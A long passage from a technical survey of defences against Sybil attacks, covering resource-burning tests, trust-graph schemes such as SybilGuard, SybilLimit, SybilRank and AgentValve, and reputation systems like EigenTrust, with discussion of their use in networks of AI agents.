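Recurring tests make honest members work even when nobody is attacking. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* gives the usual argument against them. Honest members must spend resources in proportion to what an attacker could spend, or the attacker will overwhelm them. They must also spend more than the value of what they are protecting, since otherwise an attack would be profitable. Because they have to do this every time, while the attacker can wait and spend only once, the total spent on defence soon exceeds the value of what it protects.

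Diksha Gupta, Jared Saia and Maxwell Young challenge the first step of this argument with an approach they call resource burning. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) defines this as the verifiable consumption of a resource. All the algorithms in the table keep the attacker's identities in the minority, but they differ in the total rate at which honest members must spend resources. As before, J is the rate at which honest members join and T is the attacker's spending rate.

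| Algorithm | Honest spending, up to a constant factor | Assumptions about honest members |
|---|---|---|
| CCom (2018) | J + T | None about when they join |
| GMCom (2019) | J + √(T(J + 1)) | Low turnover and no bursts of arrivals |
| Ergo (2020) | J + √(T(J + 1)), multiplied by a factor for uneven turnover | Turnover may rise or fall exponentially |

The second result comes from *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019), which also shows that no algorithm in a large class can do fundamentally better.

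*Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* describes Ergo, which sets each newcomer a puzzle. The puzzle's difficulty is one plus the number of identities that joined within roughly the usual time between two honest arrivals. Suppose honest members arrive once a minute and an attacker adds 100 identities within one minute. The first identity takes one unit of work, the second two and the last 100, for a total of 5,050. An honest newcomer who arrives right after them must do 101 units. If the attacker adds ten times as many identities, its work grows about a hundredfold, while the newcomer's grows only about tenfold.

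Ergo makes all members solve an easy puzzle at the same time whenever arrivals and departures add up to an eleventh of the membership, and it removes those that fail. The attacker can't keep more identities than its hardware can solve puzzles for at once. In simulations based on turnover in Bitcoin, BitTorrent, Ethereum and the file-sharing network Gnutella, honest members did up to about 100 times less computation than under earlier defences during the heaviest attacks.

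Ergo's proof guarantees that fewer than a sixth of identities are hostile, as long as the attacker has at most an eighteenth of the total resource. That condition is hard to meet with hash puzzles. In a network of 10,000 members who each use one laptop core, a single RTX 4090 would have about a quarter of the computing power. The square-root bound describes how resource use grows with the size of an attack, but it cannot compensate for an attacker who already has too large a share of the resource.

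These algorithms are also hard to use for a directory. Ergo needs a server to coordinate the puzzles, or a committee with an honest majority that can reach every honest member within a known time. A DHT has neither. Even if hostile nodes were a small minority overall, they could gather around one entry and capture it. Known remedies keep moving nodes to random places, which uses a lot of bandwidth even when no one is attacking. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that a DHT could be protected with nearly the same amount of work as in the table, but list this as an open problem. In practice, IPFS and Ethereum's discovery network require no work or payment for an identifier.

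### Storage

The storage tests described earlier require each identity to keep a large amount of data, which takes up disk space that members can't use for anything else. A phone or a small rented server may therefore be unable to join. These tests need less electricity than puzzles do.

Storage tests give an attacker less of an advantage than hashing does, because no special hardware lets one terabyte replace thousands. A large buyer pays less per disk, but probably not thousands of times less. Maleki and colleagues mention a 2025 design by Christoph Günther and Krzysztof Pietrzak in which an attacker's share of the nodes in a DHT cannot exceed its share of the disk space. However, the attacker can reuse the same disks in every period, so most of the cost is a single purchase. Storage tests also favour anyone who already has a lot of empty disks.

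### Internet addresses

Many networks limit how many identities can share an internet address. The check takes almost no resources to run, and most users never notice it. The exceptions are people who share an address, such as students in a dormitory or customers of a mobile operator, because together they look like one person with many identities.

Tor, for example, raised its limit on relays per IP address from two to four in February 2023, and to eight at the end of June, because IPv4 addresses had become scarce. Maleki and colleagues calculated how this affected an attacker who wanted a quarter of the relays in the small DHT that Tor uses for hidden websites. With 2,814 honest relays, the attacker needs 938 of its own. That would have taken 469 addresses under the limit of two, but takes only 118 under the limit of eight.

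The attacker's saving depends on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a relay. If an address costs five times as much as running a relay, the attacker's total cost falls from 3,283 units to 1,528, a saving of 53.5%. Across the prices the team considered, the saving ranged from 8% to 72%. The change made it easier for honest operators to add relays, and for the same reason it made an attack cheaper.

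Address limits raise an attacker's costs, and they are part of the reason isolating an Ethereum node took two addresses in 2018 and takes several hundred now. But cloud companies rent out addresses along with their machines, and LizardNSA put more than 4,000 relays on Tor from Google's cloud. IPv6, the newer kind of address, weakens a simple limit further because an ordinary customer commonly receives a block of 2⁶⁴ addresses. A network then has to count blocks instead of single addresses and guess how large a block one customer controls.

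### Money

A network can charge a fee for each identity or require a deposit, usually called a stake. Stakes are easy to check on a blockchain because everyone can see how much each participant has deposited. Gupta and colleagues do not count staking as resource burning, because it measures wealth without using it up, and they expect it to remain useful mainly for cryptocurrencies.

Fees and deposits weigh most on people with little money. A deposit also costs an attacker only the interest it would have earned, because the attacker eventually gets it back. If each identity requires a $100 deposit, a thousand identities tie up $100,000, but at a 5% interest rate the attacker gives up $5,000 a year. Deposits become a real deterrent if the network can confiscate them for misconduct, which requires proof.

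A recurring fee for each identity avoids several of the problems above, since fast hardware doesn't reduce it and last month's payment doesn't cover this month. Levine and colleagues found that recurring fees deter Sybil attacks better than one-time fees, because the cost grows with the number of identities taking part. But fees need a payment system and tie identities to financial accounts, which some honest users want to avoid.

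### Human effort

A CAPTCHA is a task, such as reading distorted letters or picking out pictures of buses, that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software. Each one takes the user a few seconds of attention. Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate that people spent 150,000 hours a day on CAPTCHAs in 2012.

An attacker can pay other people to solve CAPTCHAs. *Identity Amortization*, by Maleki and colleagues, uses prices from 2013 and 2014, when paid workers solved them for $0.70 per thousand. At that rate, a CAPTCHA adds less than a tenth of a cent to the price of an identity, far less than the hour-long puzzle at the cloud price above. So CAPTCHAs were a weak barrier to a paying attacker long before software could solve them. Current AI models can read images and operate a web browser, which undermines the assumption that a correct answer comes from a person.

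Some systems require everyone's attention at the same time, so that one person can't pass the test twice. Idena, a blockchain, makes its members renew their identities in simultaneous sessions. Such systems are meant to establish that each member is a different human, as are the personhood credentials discussed later.

### What proof of work and proof of stake protect

Bitcoin and Ethereum are the largest systems that rely on costly resources. Such systems don't have to count their members, because influence over the ledger depends on those resources. In Bitcoin's proof of work, miners use computing power to solve hash puzzles, and in Ethereum's proof of stake, participants lock up deposits.

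This protects agreement on the ledger but uses a lot of electricity. In May 2020, Bitcoin was using about 58 terawatt-hours a year, which Gupta and colleagues compare to the consumption of Bangladesh. One mining machine does as much hashing as tens of millions of ordinary processor cores, so a person with a laptop has practically no influence.

Neither method protects a node's connections. Nodes choose their contacts from lists of addresses and identifiers, and nobody has to mine or deposit anything to appear on those lists. Researchers isolated Ethereum nodes in 2018, and again after its switch to proof of stake, using internet addresses but no share of the computing power or deposits. This gap also affects the ledger, because proofs about blockchains commonly assume that a message from one honest participant reaches all the others within a known time, and an eclipse attack makes that assumption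 false for its victim.

A network could require every contact to put up a deposit, as AetherWeave does, or to show recent work. Putting an agent registry on a blockchain does not automatically provide this protection. The ledger can reliably show that a thousand agents registered and paid their fees, even if they all belong to one principal. An assistant with hostile contacts also may not receive the latest entries.

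### When honest members are cheap software

Most of these tests date from when honest participants were people with computers, but an honest participant in an agent network may be a program that somebody started a minute ago. None of these studies tried the tests on agents, so what follows is inference from the older tests.

Honest and hostile operators can look alike. A hosting company may run 10,000 agents for 10,000 customers on shared machines and addresses, while an attacker runs 10,000 agents for itself on the same kind of machines. A test of computing power measures their hardware, so both can pass or fail it equally. A test of intelligence, with problems that only a capable model can solve, may filter out simple scripts. But it doesn't show how many principals are behind the agents, because one model can answer under any number of names. A CAPTCHA that works would exclude the honest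 agents too, unless their owners solved it for them.

Registration fees favor operators who expect the most income per identity, and those operators may not be honest. If a registry charges $50 per agent, someone who wants a thousand names for advertising has to pay $50,000 and may give up. But a hobbyist whose agent earns $2 a month needs more than two years to recover the fee, while a thief who expects to steal $500 with each identity will pay it.

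Higher prices can hurt only honest users. In one phone-verification example in *Identity Amortization*, an honest user buys a single verification code, while an attacker buys SIM cards and uses each for five accounts. Raising the price of a code by one cent costs the honest user a cent and the attacker nothing. Limiting each number to three accounts removes the attacker's saving without raising the price of a first account, but it inconveniences people who have a good reason to keep several accounts.

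Short-lived agents are a third difficulty. Ergo treats every arrival as a new identity, so an operator that starts an agent for each task would have to pass the entry test each time, and the test would take the most work during an attack. It would make more sense to test the operator once and let its agents share one identity, which would also show other members that the agents belong together.

One reply to these objections is to charge for what an identity may do instead of for its existence. Searching a directory could be free, and listing an agent could carry a small charge. Storing other people's directory entries could require recurring work, and accepting payments could require a deposit. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that a website fight fake product reviews by charging for each post, and charging more when its software detects a wave of spam. Maleki and colleagues suggest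 that a node accept only contacts that have done the work for the current period.

A deposit that matches the possible damage makes stealing unprofitable, however many identities an attacker uses. If an agent can steal at most $200 from its open jobs and loses a $200 deposit when it does, it gains nothing, so the network doesn't need to know how many principals there are. The deposit has to cover all open jobs together, or the agent could accept twenty at once and cheat on every one. A hobbyist could start with small jobs and a small deposit.

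A deposit only works against misconduct that somebody can prove. A client can show that a flight it paid for was never booked, but may not be able to show that a market analysis was careless. An agent that quietly records other people's searches, as some nodes on BitTorrent did, would keep its deposit. A directory node that withholds an entry would also keep its deposit, because an honest node may return the same empty answer.

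## Defences that use the graph of trust between participants

Some defences require newcomers to solve puzzles, pay fees or post deposits before joining a network. Others rely on the trust of existing members, which is harder for an attacker to obtain. A program can create a million identities, but somebody has to deceive an honest person to gain each link of trust from that person to one of them.

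In a graph where identities are nodes and links of trust are edges, the honest identities form one region and the Sybil identities another. An attacker can create as many edges as it likes inside its own region, but the number of edges between the two regions, called attack edges, depends on how many honest people it has fooled. A million Sybil identities may therefore be connected to the honest region by only a few dozen attack edges. Defences that use this limit avoid the weakness that Douceur found in simple vouching, where a few accepted Sybil identities can bring in any number of others.

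### SybilGuard: routes that have to meet

No member has the map of the whole network that it would need to find the thin connection directly. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) describes a method in which each member deals only with its own friends and the strangers it wants to check. A link in the graph represents a strong relationship, such as one between relatives or colleagues. The two friends confirm it with a secret key that they exchange outside the network.

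Each member picks a random rule for passing on messages and then keeps it. For example, if Ann's three friends are Ben, Cem and Dia, her rule might send messages that arrive from Ben on to Cem, those from Cem on to Dia, and those from Dia on to Ben. A random route is a path that follows these rules from member to member. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on, because each later member forwards them the same way.

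To check a stranger, a member compares the stranger's route with its own. The member accepts the stranger if the routes cross and the person at the crossing has the stranger's key on record. Two honest routes nearly always cross. In a network of a million people, each route has about 2,000 steps. If each step reached a random person, two routes would have four people in common on average, and the chance of having none would be below 2%.

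A Sybil identity's route can reach the honest region only over an attack edge. All routes that enter over the same attack edge merge, so they differ only in how many steps they have left, which can take at most about 2,000 values. Each of these routes can register only one key. An attack edge therefore admits at most about 2,000 Sybil identities, however many the attacker creates.

That limit is too loose for many uses. With 500 attack edges, the attacker could match a million honest members in number. Longer routes are also more likely to enter the Sybil region, where the attacker controls them. With g attack edges and n honest members, the probability that a route of l steps enters the region is at most gl/n on average. For 100 attack edges, 2,000 steps and a million honest members, this bound is 20%.

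### SybilLimit: many short routes

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaces the long route with thousands of short ones. In a simulation on a copy of the social network Friendster with 932,512 members and 7.8 million links, each member sent out 8,000 routes of ten steps.

The person at the end of a stranger's route records the stranger's key under the last link that the route crossed. The member checking the stranger has its own list of 8,000 last links. It accepts the stranger if one of these links is also on the stranger's list and the person at the end of that link confirms the key. Friendster had about 15.7 million links, counting each direction separately, so two honest members could expect about four matches (8,000 × 8,000 / 15.7 million).

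In each round of routes, the attacker can claim at most as many last links over one attack edge as a route has steps, so shortening routes from 2,000 steps to ten lowers this limit from 2,000 to ten. Some of a member's 8,000 routes will still stray into the Sybil region, where the attacker can invent matches. The member therefore counts how many strangers it has accepted through each of its last links, and stops accepting more through any link whose count is far above the average.

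| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a route in a network of a million | About 2,000 steps | About 10 steps |
| Sybil identities accepted per attack edge | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges needed to outnumber a million honest members | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based on the same property of the graph can do much better. An attacker can attach a few Sybil identities to each attack edge, and the result has the same shape as an ordinary group of friends. Both methods' guarantees exclude a small fraction of honest members, mostly those close to an attack edge.

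### How fast real networks mix

Both methods assume that no part of the honest region is connected to the rest of it by only a few links. The usual measure of this is mixing time, the number of steps a random walk takes before its position no longer reveals roughly where it began. Each step moves from the current person to one of their friends, chosen at random. A walk takes a long time to leave a region that has few links to the rest of the network, so such regions lengthen the mixing time.

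SybilLimit needs a mixing time that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Its designers found that routes of 10 steps worked on Friendster and the blogging site LiveJournal. Routes of 15 steps worked on DBLP, a database of computer science papers, when they counted co-authors as friends. They took these results as the first evidence that large social networks mix fast.

Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), measured the property itself. They used a lower bound that depends on μ, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the graph, which is closer to 1 the slower the graph mixes:

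T(ε) ≥ μ / (2(1 − μ)) × ln(1 / (2ε))

Here T is the mixing time and ε is the remaining error. An error of 0.1 means the walker's chance of being in any given group of people is within ten percentage points of its long-run value. For DBLP, μ was 0.997494, so the walk needs at least 199 × 1.61, or about 320, steps to reach that error. The figure was about 1,500 to 2,500 steps for the LiveJournal samples and a few hundred for three small networks of physicists who wrote papers together.

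These figures describe the worst starting points. Walks from most people mixed faster, but still took more than 10 or 15 steps. Mohaisen and colleagues offer two explanations for why SybilLimit had still seemed to work. It may tolerate a larger error than its proofs assume, and its designers had removed members with fewer than five links before testing it. Trimming DBLP this way cut the error after 100 steps from about 0.2 to 0.03, but it also shrank the network from 614,981 people to 145,497, so a real service that did the same would exclude about three-quarters of its users.

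Longer routes are not a good remedy, because the number of Sybil identities admitted per attack edge grows with route length. If SybilLimit needed routes of 300 steps, each attack edge might admit a few hundred of them.

Mohaisen and colleagues also found that networks whose links require real acquaintance, such as co-authorship, tended to mix more slowly than those in which people link to strangers. LiveJournal, the slowest of all, is an exception. To the extent that the pattern holds, it is a problem for these defences, which need links that are both hard to obtain and spread evenly across the network.

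### Honest groups that look like Sybil regions

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other schemes. Each scheme starts from one trusted member and in effect ranks everyone else by how well connected they are to that member. On an artificial network of two communities with 256 members each, all four schemes ranked the trusted member's own community first, but their rankings had little else in common. An ordinary program for finding communities, not designed with attackers in mind, found Sybil identities about as well as these schemes did.

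This works if all honest members form one community. To test what happens when they don't, the team took 512 honest members and gradually moved links until only five connected one half to the other. At each stage, it attached 256 Sybil identities with 40 random attack edges. As the halves drew apart, the schemes' accuracy fell almost to that of a random ranking. At the last stage, the trusted member's half had five links to the other honest half but on average about 20 to the Sybil region, so the Sybil identities appeared more closely connected to the trusted member than the other honest half did.

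Across eight real networks, the schemes also did worse the more clearly a network divided into communities, with a correlation of −0.81. Attackers could gain much more from a few links by placing them close to the trusted member instead of at random.

Based on such results, Lorenzo Alvisi and colleagues proposed in a 2013 review that these defences give each honest member a reliable list of the members around it, rather than try to classify everyone in the network. This is easier to achieve, but it helps less when an agent is looking for a supplier it has never dealt with.

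### Renren: fake accounts with real friends

The tests described so far used real networks but artificial attackers. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) used records from Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users, to study more than 660,000 fake accounts that the company had banned.

Over 70% of the fake accounts had no links to other fakes. Most of the rest belonged to one cluster of 63,541 accounts, which had 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 to real users, or about 155 real friends per fake account. If SybilLimit's figure of about ten Sybil identities per attack edge held on Renren, this cluster's links to real users would have been enough to admit about 98 million Sybils.

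Most links between fake accounts were accidental. Attackers used software that looked for popular users and sent them friend requests. One version sold for $37. The software sometimes picked other fake accounts, because successful ones were popular too, and fake accounts accepted almost every request they received.

Users were more careful than these numbers suggest. In a sample of 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, they accepted 26% of requests from the fakes, compared with 79% of those from real people. But requests are free to send, and at that rate a fake account needs about 600 of them to make 155 friends. The fakes improved their chances by using attractive photographs and approaching people who already had many friends.

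The Renren findings show that links made by clicking "accept" are not hard for an attacker to obtain. They do not refute SybilGuard's mathematics, since Yu and colleagues had said that a link should mean much more than friendship in a chat room. But they weaken SybilLimit's evidence, because two of the three real networks used to test mixing, Friendster and LiveJournal, consisted of links made online.

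The fakes sent many friend requests, had most of them refused, and made friends who did not know one another. A simple detector based on these signs caught 98.7% of the fakes in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. Renren deployed a version in August 2010, and it led to about 100,000 bans in six months. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a later system for Facebook that also uses people's responses to friend requests. It can identify new fake accounts that have sent only a few requests.

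### SybilRank: what worked at Tuenti

On a network of 120 million accounts, a false alarm rate of 0.5% would affect 600,000 people. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), therefore designed their program, SybilRank, to rank accounts rather than automatically sort them into real and fake. It puts the most suspicious accounts at the bottom of the list, so that human reviewers know where to start.

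The operator first picks some accounts its staff have confirmed as real and divides all the trust in the network among them. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The program stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, before much trust has leaked over the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts gain no advantage, and sorts the accounts by the result.

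Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a group of five real accounts and a group of four fake ones, connected by a single attack edge. After four rounds, the fakes hold 15% of the trust. If the process ran indefinitely, they would hold 46%, and the ranking would be useless.

SybilRank handles separate communities by first looking for them and then confirming that some accounts in each are genuine. At Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network with 11 million users, this required inspecting only about 100 accounts. Tuenti employed 14 people full time to review the approximately 12,000 abuse reports it received on an average day, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.

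Almost all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. The staff could therefore find 18 times as many fakes in the same time. These figures don't measure how many fake accounts SybilRank missed. It gives a good rank to any fake account that has befriended enough real users, and its designers say that it targets accounts that attackers create cheaply and in bulk.

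Íntegro, a later system described in Boshmaf (2016), addresses that weakness by predicting which real users are likely to befriend fakes and giving their links less weight. When Tuenti tried it, the share of suspected accounts that were fake was up to ten times as high as with SybilRank. This result and the 90% above must refer to different parts of the list, since ten times 90% would exceed 100%.

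Deliberate infiltration has been harder to catch. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted fake accounts on Facebook. The company's automated defences found only 20% of them, and they found nearly all of those because users had reported them.

Renren, Tuenti and Facebook each had a single operator that could see every link and often every refused request, and two of them had staff check the results. SybilGuard and SybilLimit were meant for networks without such an operator. In 2012, Cao and colleagues found little evidence that companies had widely adopted the earlier schemes.

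### Limiting the damage instead of finding the culprits

A network can limit the votes, messages or money that flow over each link instead of trying to work out which identities are Sybils. The combined capacity of the attack edges then limits what the attacker can get, even if nobody knows where those edges are.

In network flow theory, a cut is a set of links whose removal separates a sender from a receiver, and the flow between them cannot exceed the total capacity of those links. The attack edges form a cut between the honest region and the Sybil region, so adding identities or links within the Sybil region does not increase how much can flow between the two.

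SumUp, which Tran and colleagues published in 2009, applies this to online voting. A vote counts only if it can reach the vote collector along links with spare capacity. Far from the collector, each link carries a single vote, so an attacker with 100 attack edges there can cast about 100 votes, however many identities it creates. Links near the collector must carry more so that honest votes can get through, which makes this inner zone the weak point. Viswanath and colleagues tested SumUp with 100 attack edges and found that its accuracy varied widely between networks, because the zone sometimes included a Sybil identity, which could then cast many false votes.

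Bazaar, a 2011 design by Post, Shah and Mislove, applies the idea to online marketplaces. A purchase temporarily uses up capacity on the paths between buyer and seller. If the buyer reports fraud, that capacity is permanently lost. Bazaar relies on a central marketplace to keep the accounts.

### AgentValve: the same idea for payments between agents

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) adapts Bazaar's method to AI agents that pay one another without a central operator. A program on a blockchain records each agent's trust in another as an amount of money, and allows a payment only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the recipient.

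Suppose two honest agents, A and C, trust each other, and each trusts an attacker's agent B with up to 10 units. B creates four more identities and declares that they trust one another with 1,000 units each. If A wants to pay one of them 15 units, the payment can use all 10 units of A's link to B and 5 of C's. That leaves 5 units for further payments from A or C to any identity B controls. The two honest agents can have at most 20 units at risk at one time, even if there are 10,000 Sybil identities behind the two links. If agents instead paid up to 20 units to every identity with good ratings, 10,000 such identities could put 200,000 units at risk.

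The payer's verdict on the work decides what happens to the trust that a payment has tied up:

| Payer's verdict | Trust along the route | Payer's direct trust in the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Available again | Rises by the amount paid |
| Neutral, or no answer in time | Available again | Unchanged |
| Negative | Lost permanently | No increase |

A malicious buyer can also abuse verdicts by sending payments through honest agents and then complaining falsely, which destroys trust between those agents. AgentValve limits this by capping the number of links in a route. Each false complaint also uses up the attacker's own recorded trust in honest agents, which the attacker needs to route payments through them. That trust grows only when the attacker pays honest agents and gives positive verdicts. The total trust destroyed is proven to be at most (H − 1) times the total attackers have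 paid honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links in a route. With routes of up to six links, $10 of payments could destroy at most $50 of trust. This limit does not account for any of the $10 that the attacker may recover as refunds or useful services.

AgentValve's trust graph starts from a set of "TrustRoots", agents that the design assumes to be honest. A new supplier can pay a nonrefundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from one of them. Someone who pays $20 and then cheats customers out of $20 gains nothing, even if they split the fee among many identities. Whoever sets up the system decides who picks the TrustRoots, so the design still relies on a trusted party in a small role.

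### What the AgentValve tests show

Zhang and colleagues built a graph of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The median link could carry about $12 at the exchange rate they used. They marked parts of the graph as hostile and added between one and 10,000 Sybil identities. The amount at risk stayed the same regardless of the number of identities, while under two simpler rules based on overall ratings it grew in proportion to that number. This confirms that the program does what the proof requires. The experiment kept the attack edges fixed, so it provides little evidence of how many a real attacker could obtain.

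In a test of 100 honest payments on the Ethereum graph, the links between payer and recipient could not carry the amount by any route in 44 cases. AgentValve allowed half of the payments with the most generous route limits tested and 13% with the strictest. On an artificial graph of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the generous limits allowed every payment. A young market would therefore have to refuse many honest customers to get this protection.

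Processing a payment to a supplier whom the buyer already trusts directly costs about $0.04 to $0.21, roughly three times as much as a plain transfer of the same kind. This is the common case. In the Ethereum data, 87% of transfers were between pairs that had dealt with each other before. At the same prices, a payment to a stranger over eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56, and one that has to be split among eight such routes costs up to about $3.40. The verdict afterwards adds at most a few cents.

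The limit of 20 units in the example can also rise over time. If B does a job worth 10 units well and A is satisfied, A's trust in B rises to 20 units and the total at risk to 30. A patient attacker can do good work until it has gathered enough trust to make cheating worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system treats the silence as neutral and frees the trust, so the attacker can use it again. A longer deadline would help, but it would tie up honest agents' trust for longer, and a malicious buyer could exploit that by repeatedly reserving routes and letting the deadline pass.

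AgentValve has not been in use. The team ran it on a private test blockchain on a single server.

### Which links between agents are costly?

No study here tested any of these schemes on a working network of agents, so their value there can only be inferred. It depends mostly on whether agents have links that an attacker cannot easily obtain.

Links that agents form on their own initiative seem a poor basis for a trust graph. Renren users, each using their own judgement, turned down three-quarters of fake requests. But thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a message that persuades one of them to trust a stranger could persuade many, and the attacker would gain thousands of attack edges from one deception. Ratings in open registries such as ERC-8004 are also too easy to create to serve as links of trust.

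Payments are better evidence if the money goes to honest agents. An attacker can pass the same dollar among its own identities repeatedly, but this adds nothing to the cut. Under AgentValve's rules, a supplier can gain an honest buyer's trust only by doing work that the buyer approves of or by buying trust from a TrustRoot. An attack edge then costs roughly as much as doing that work, and the attacker gets paid for it. This resembles the deposits described earlier, except that the limit is set by the buyer's own experience rather than by a sum that the supplier has locked up.

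The hardest links to form are probably those between organisations, such as contracts or the decision by AGNTCY's maintainers to admit a partner, because they take people's time and usually involve a legal identity. SybilGuard and SybilLimit assume that each honest person has one identity. A company that runs 10,000 agents behind a few links to the outside looks like a Sybil region in the graph, and a scheme like those that Viswanath and colleagues studied would probably treat it as one. Linking organisations rather than individual agents avoids this problem if each company's agents share one identity, which would also help with the entry tests described earlier.

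But a graph of contracts would be sparse and divided by industry and country. The measurements of mixing and community structure suggest that SybilLimit would do badly on it, rejecting honest firms from other sectors. Schemes that limit flows would also fail, by refusing payments between firms with no chain of partners connecting them, but they would not label those firms as fake.

When an attacker takes over an honest member, Yu and colleagues count that member as a Sybil identity, and all of its links become attack edges. If someone hijacks a booking agent with 1,000 partners, the attacker gains up to 1,000 attack edges at once. Limits on each link still cap the total loss at the sum of what all those partners had trusted the agent with.

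The nearest existing design for the directory itself is Whānau, a DHT that uses random walks through a social network to choose each node's contacts. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) lists it as depending on fast mixing and trusted links, as SybilLimit does. Whānau's designers tested walks of up to 80 steps, but Mohaisen and colleagues point out that the results on LiveJournal were still far from even at that length. Flow limits can cap what an assistant loses to a dishonest supplier, but they can't stop a hostile directory node from hiding an honest supplier's entry, because hiding it involves no payment to limit.

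Publishing the graph also exposes business relationships. AgentValve keeps its graph on a public blockchain so that anyone can work out a route, which lets competitors see which suppliers a company uses and how much it trusts them. In SybilGuard, by contrast, members know only their own friends. Companies may be willing to reveal their supplier links to a marketplace operator but not to everyone, and the network then depends on a central party again.

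## Reputation scores in theory, simulation and file sharing

Most online marketplaces use ratings to judge strangers. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) describes eBay's early system, in which buyers and sellers rated each other after each sale and a user's score was the sum of their ratings from the last six months. An agent registry could do the same, with +1 for a good job and −1 for a bad one.

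Such a sum is informative if each rating comes from a different customer. If identities are easy to create, an agent can undermine the sum in three ways. It can praise itself through Sybil identities that pose as satisfied customers. It can use the same identities to slander its rivals. After cheating, it can also abandon its identity for a new one, which researchers call whitewashing. A whitewasher needs only one identity at a time, so a limit on simultaneous identities would not stop it.

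### What newcomers pay for other people's fresh starts

In a 2001 journal paper, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick worked out the harm whitewashing does. Their 1999 draft, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, models a large community whose members pair up at random in each round. Two members who cooperate gain 1 each. A member who cheats a cooperating partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up what each identity has done before, and after every round newcomers replace a fixed share of the members.

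When nobody can change names, members can sustain cooperation just by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheater who can change names freely escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one vandal or one accidental error would end all cooperation.

A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members, who sometimes cheat them in return. If a tenth of the members leave each round, established members must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, according to Friedman and Resnick's formula. On average, a newcomer loses slightly in the first round, while an established member gains about 1.06. Someone who cheats and returns under a new name is therefore 1.11 worse off in the next round. One member in ten would have left by then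 anyway, so the expected penalty is 1.11 × 0.9, or 1, which cancels the extra 1 gained by cheating.

If α is the share of members who leave each round, the community as a whole loses this fraction of what full cooperation would bring:

α / (2 − α)

The loss is about 5% when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick proved that if α is below 0.3, no stable pattern of behaviour does noticeably better in a large community with occasional mistakes. Newcomers have to be worse off than established members, because otherwise members would benefit from whitewashing. Letting established members take something from newcomers creates that difference with the least overall loss, because part of what newcomers lose goes to someone else.

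Examples of this suspicion of newcomers are easy to find. eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship at once to an established buyer. An online group of about 400 parents of premature babies discovered that one participant had deceived them for months. The group then asked members for information so that a coordinator could check who they were, which put off some genuine newcomers.

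If the model carries over to agents, protecting a network this way causes the greatest loss when identities are short-lived. The loss is about 0.5% if identities last 100 rounds on average, but 14% if they last four. This inference assumes that agents meet at random and that everyone can see their histories. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees and pseudonyms that a trusted intermediary issues only once to each person. Such pseudonyms are an early form of the credentials discussed later.

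### EigenTrust step by step

EigenTrust, from 2003, addresses self-praise by giving more weight to raters who themselves have high scores. Each member i first takes its satisfactory downloads from member j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives sᵢⱼ. It then turns this into a share of its total trust:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0)

Every member thus has exactly one unit of trust to hand out, so an attacker cannot give a friend an unlimited score. Negative values count as zero, which makes slander much less effective but also gives a known cheat the same score as a stranger.

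In an example network of four peers, A and B are honest, while X and Y belong to one attacker. A has dealt only with B and gives B all its trust. B gives three-quarters of its trust to A and a quarter to X, which once sent it a genuine file. X and Y give all their trust to each other.

All four members start with a score of 25%. In each round, every member passes its score on to others in the proportions above. In the first round, A gets three-quarters of B's 25%, or 19%, and B gets A's 25%. X gets a quarter of B's score and all of Y's, or 31%, and Y gets X's 25%. Trust that reaches X or Y never returns to A or B, so X and Y hold 97% of the total after 20 rounds.

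Pre-trusted members prevent this. They are a few participants, such as the network's designers, whom the system trusts from the start. In every round, a fixed fraction a of all trust returns to them:

new scores = (1 − a) × (trust passed on through ratings) + a × (pre-trusted members' shares)

The table shows the results if A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2. In the last column, X has no helper and rates nobody, so EigenTrust passes X's trust to the pre-trusted members.

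| Member | No pre-trusted member, after 20 rounds | A pre-trusted | A pre-trusted, X alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 38% | 51% |
| B | 1% | 31% | 41% |
| X | 49% | 17% | 8% |
| Y | 49% | 14% | – |

With A pre-trusted, X and Y together hold 31%, and they would hold nothing without B's one good rating. A thousand more identities that rated only one another would share the same 31%. But Y's help doubles X's own score, so an attacker still gains from creating false identities.

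*Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) found the same effect in a simulated marketplace. A single Sybil identity measurably raised an attacker's EigenTrust score, and with 50, the score more than doubled. When the attacker was a pre-trusted member, its Sybil identities had scores nine times as high on average. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if a pre-trusted member joins the attackers. They recommend choosing very few pre-trusted members, but leave open how to choose them.

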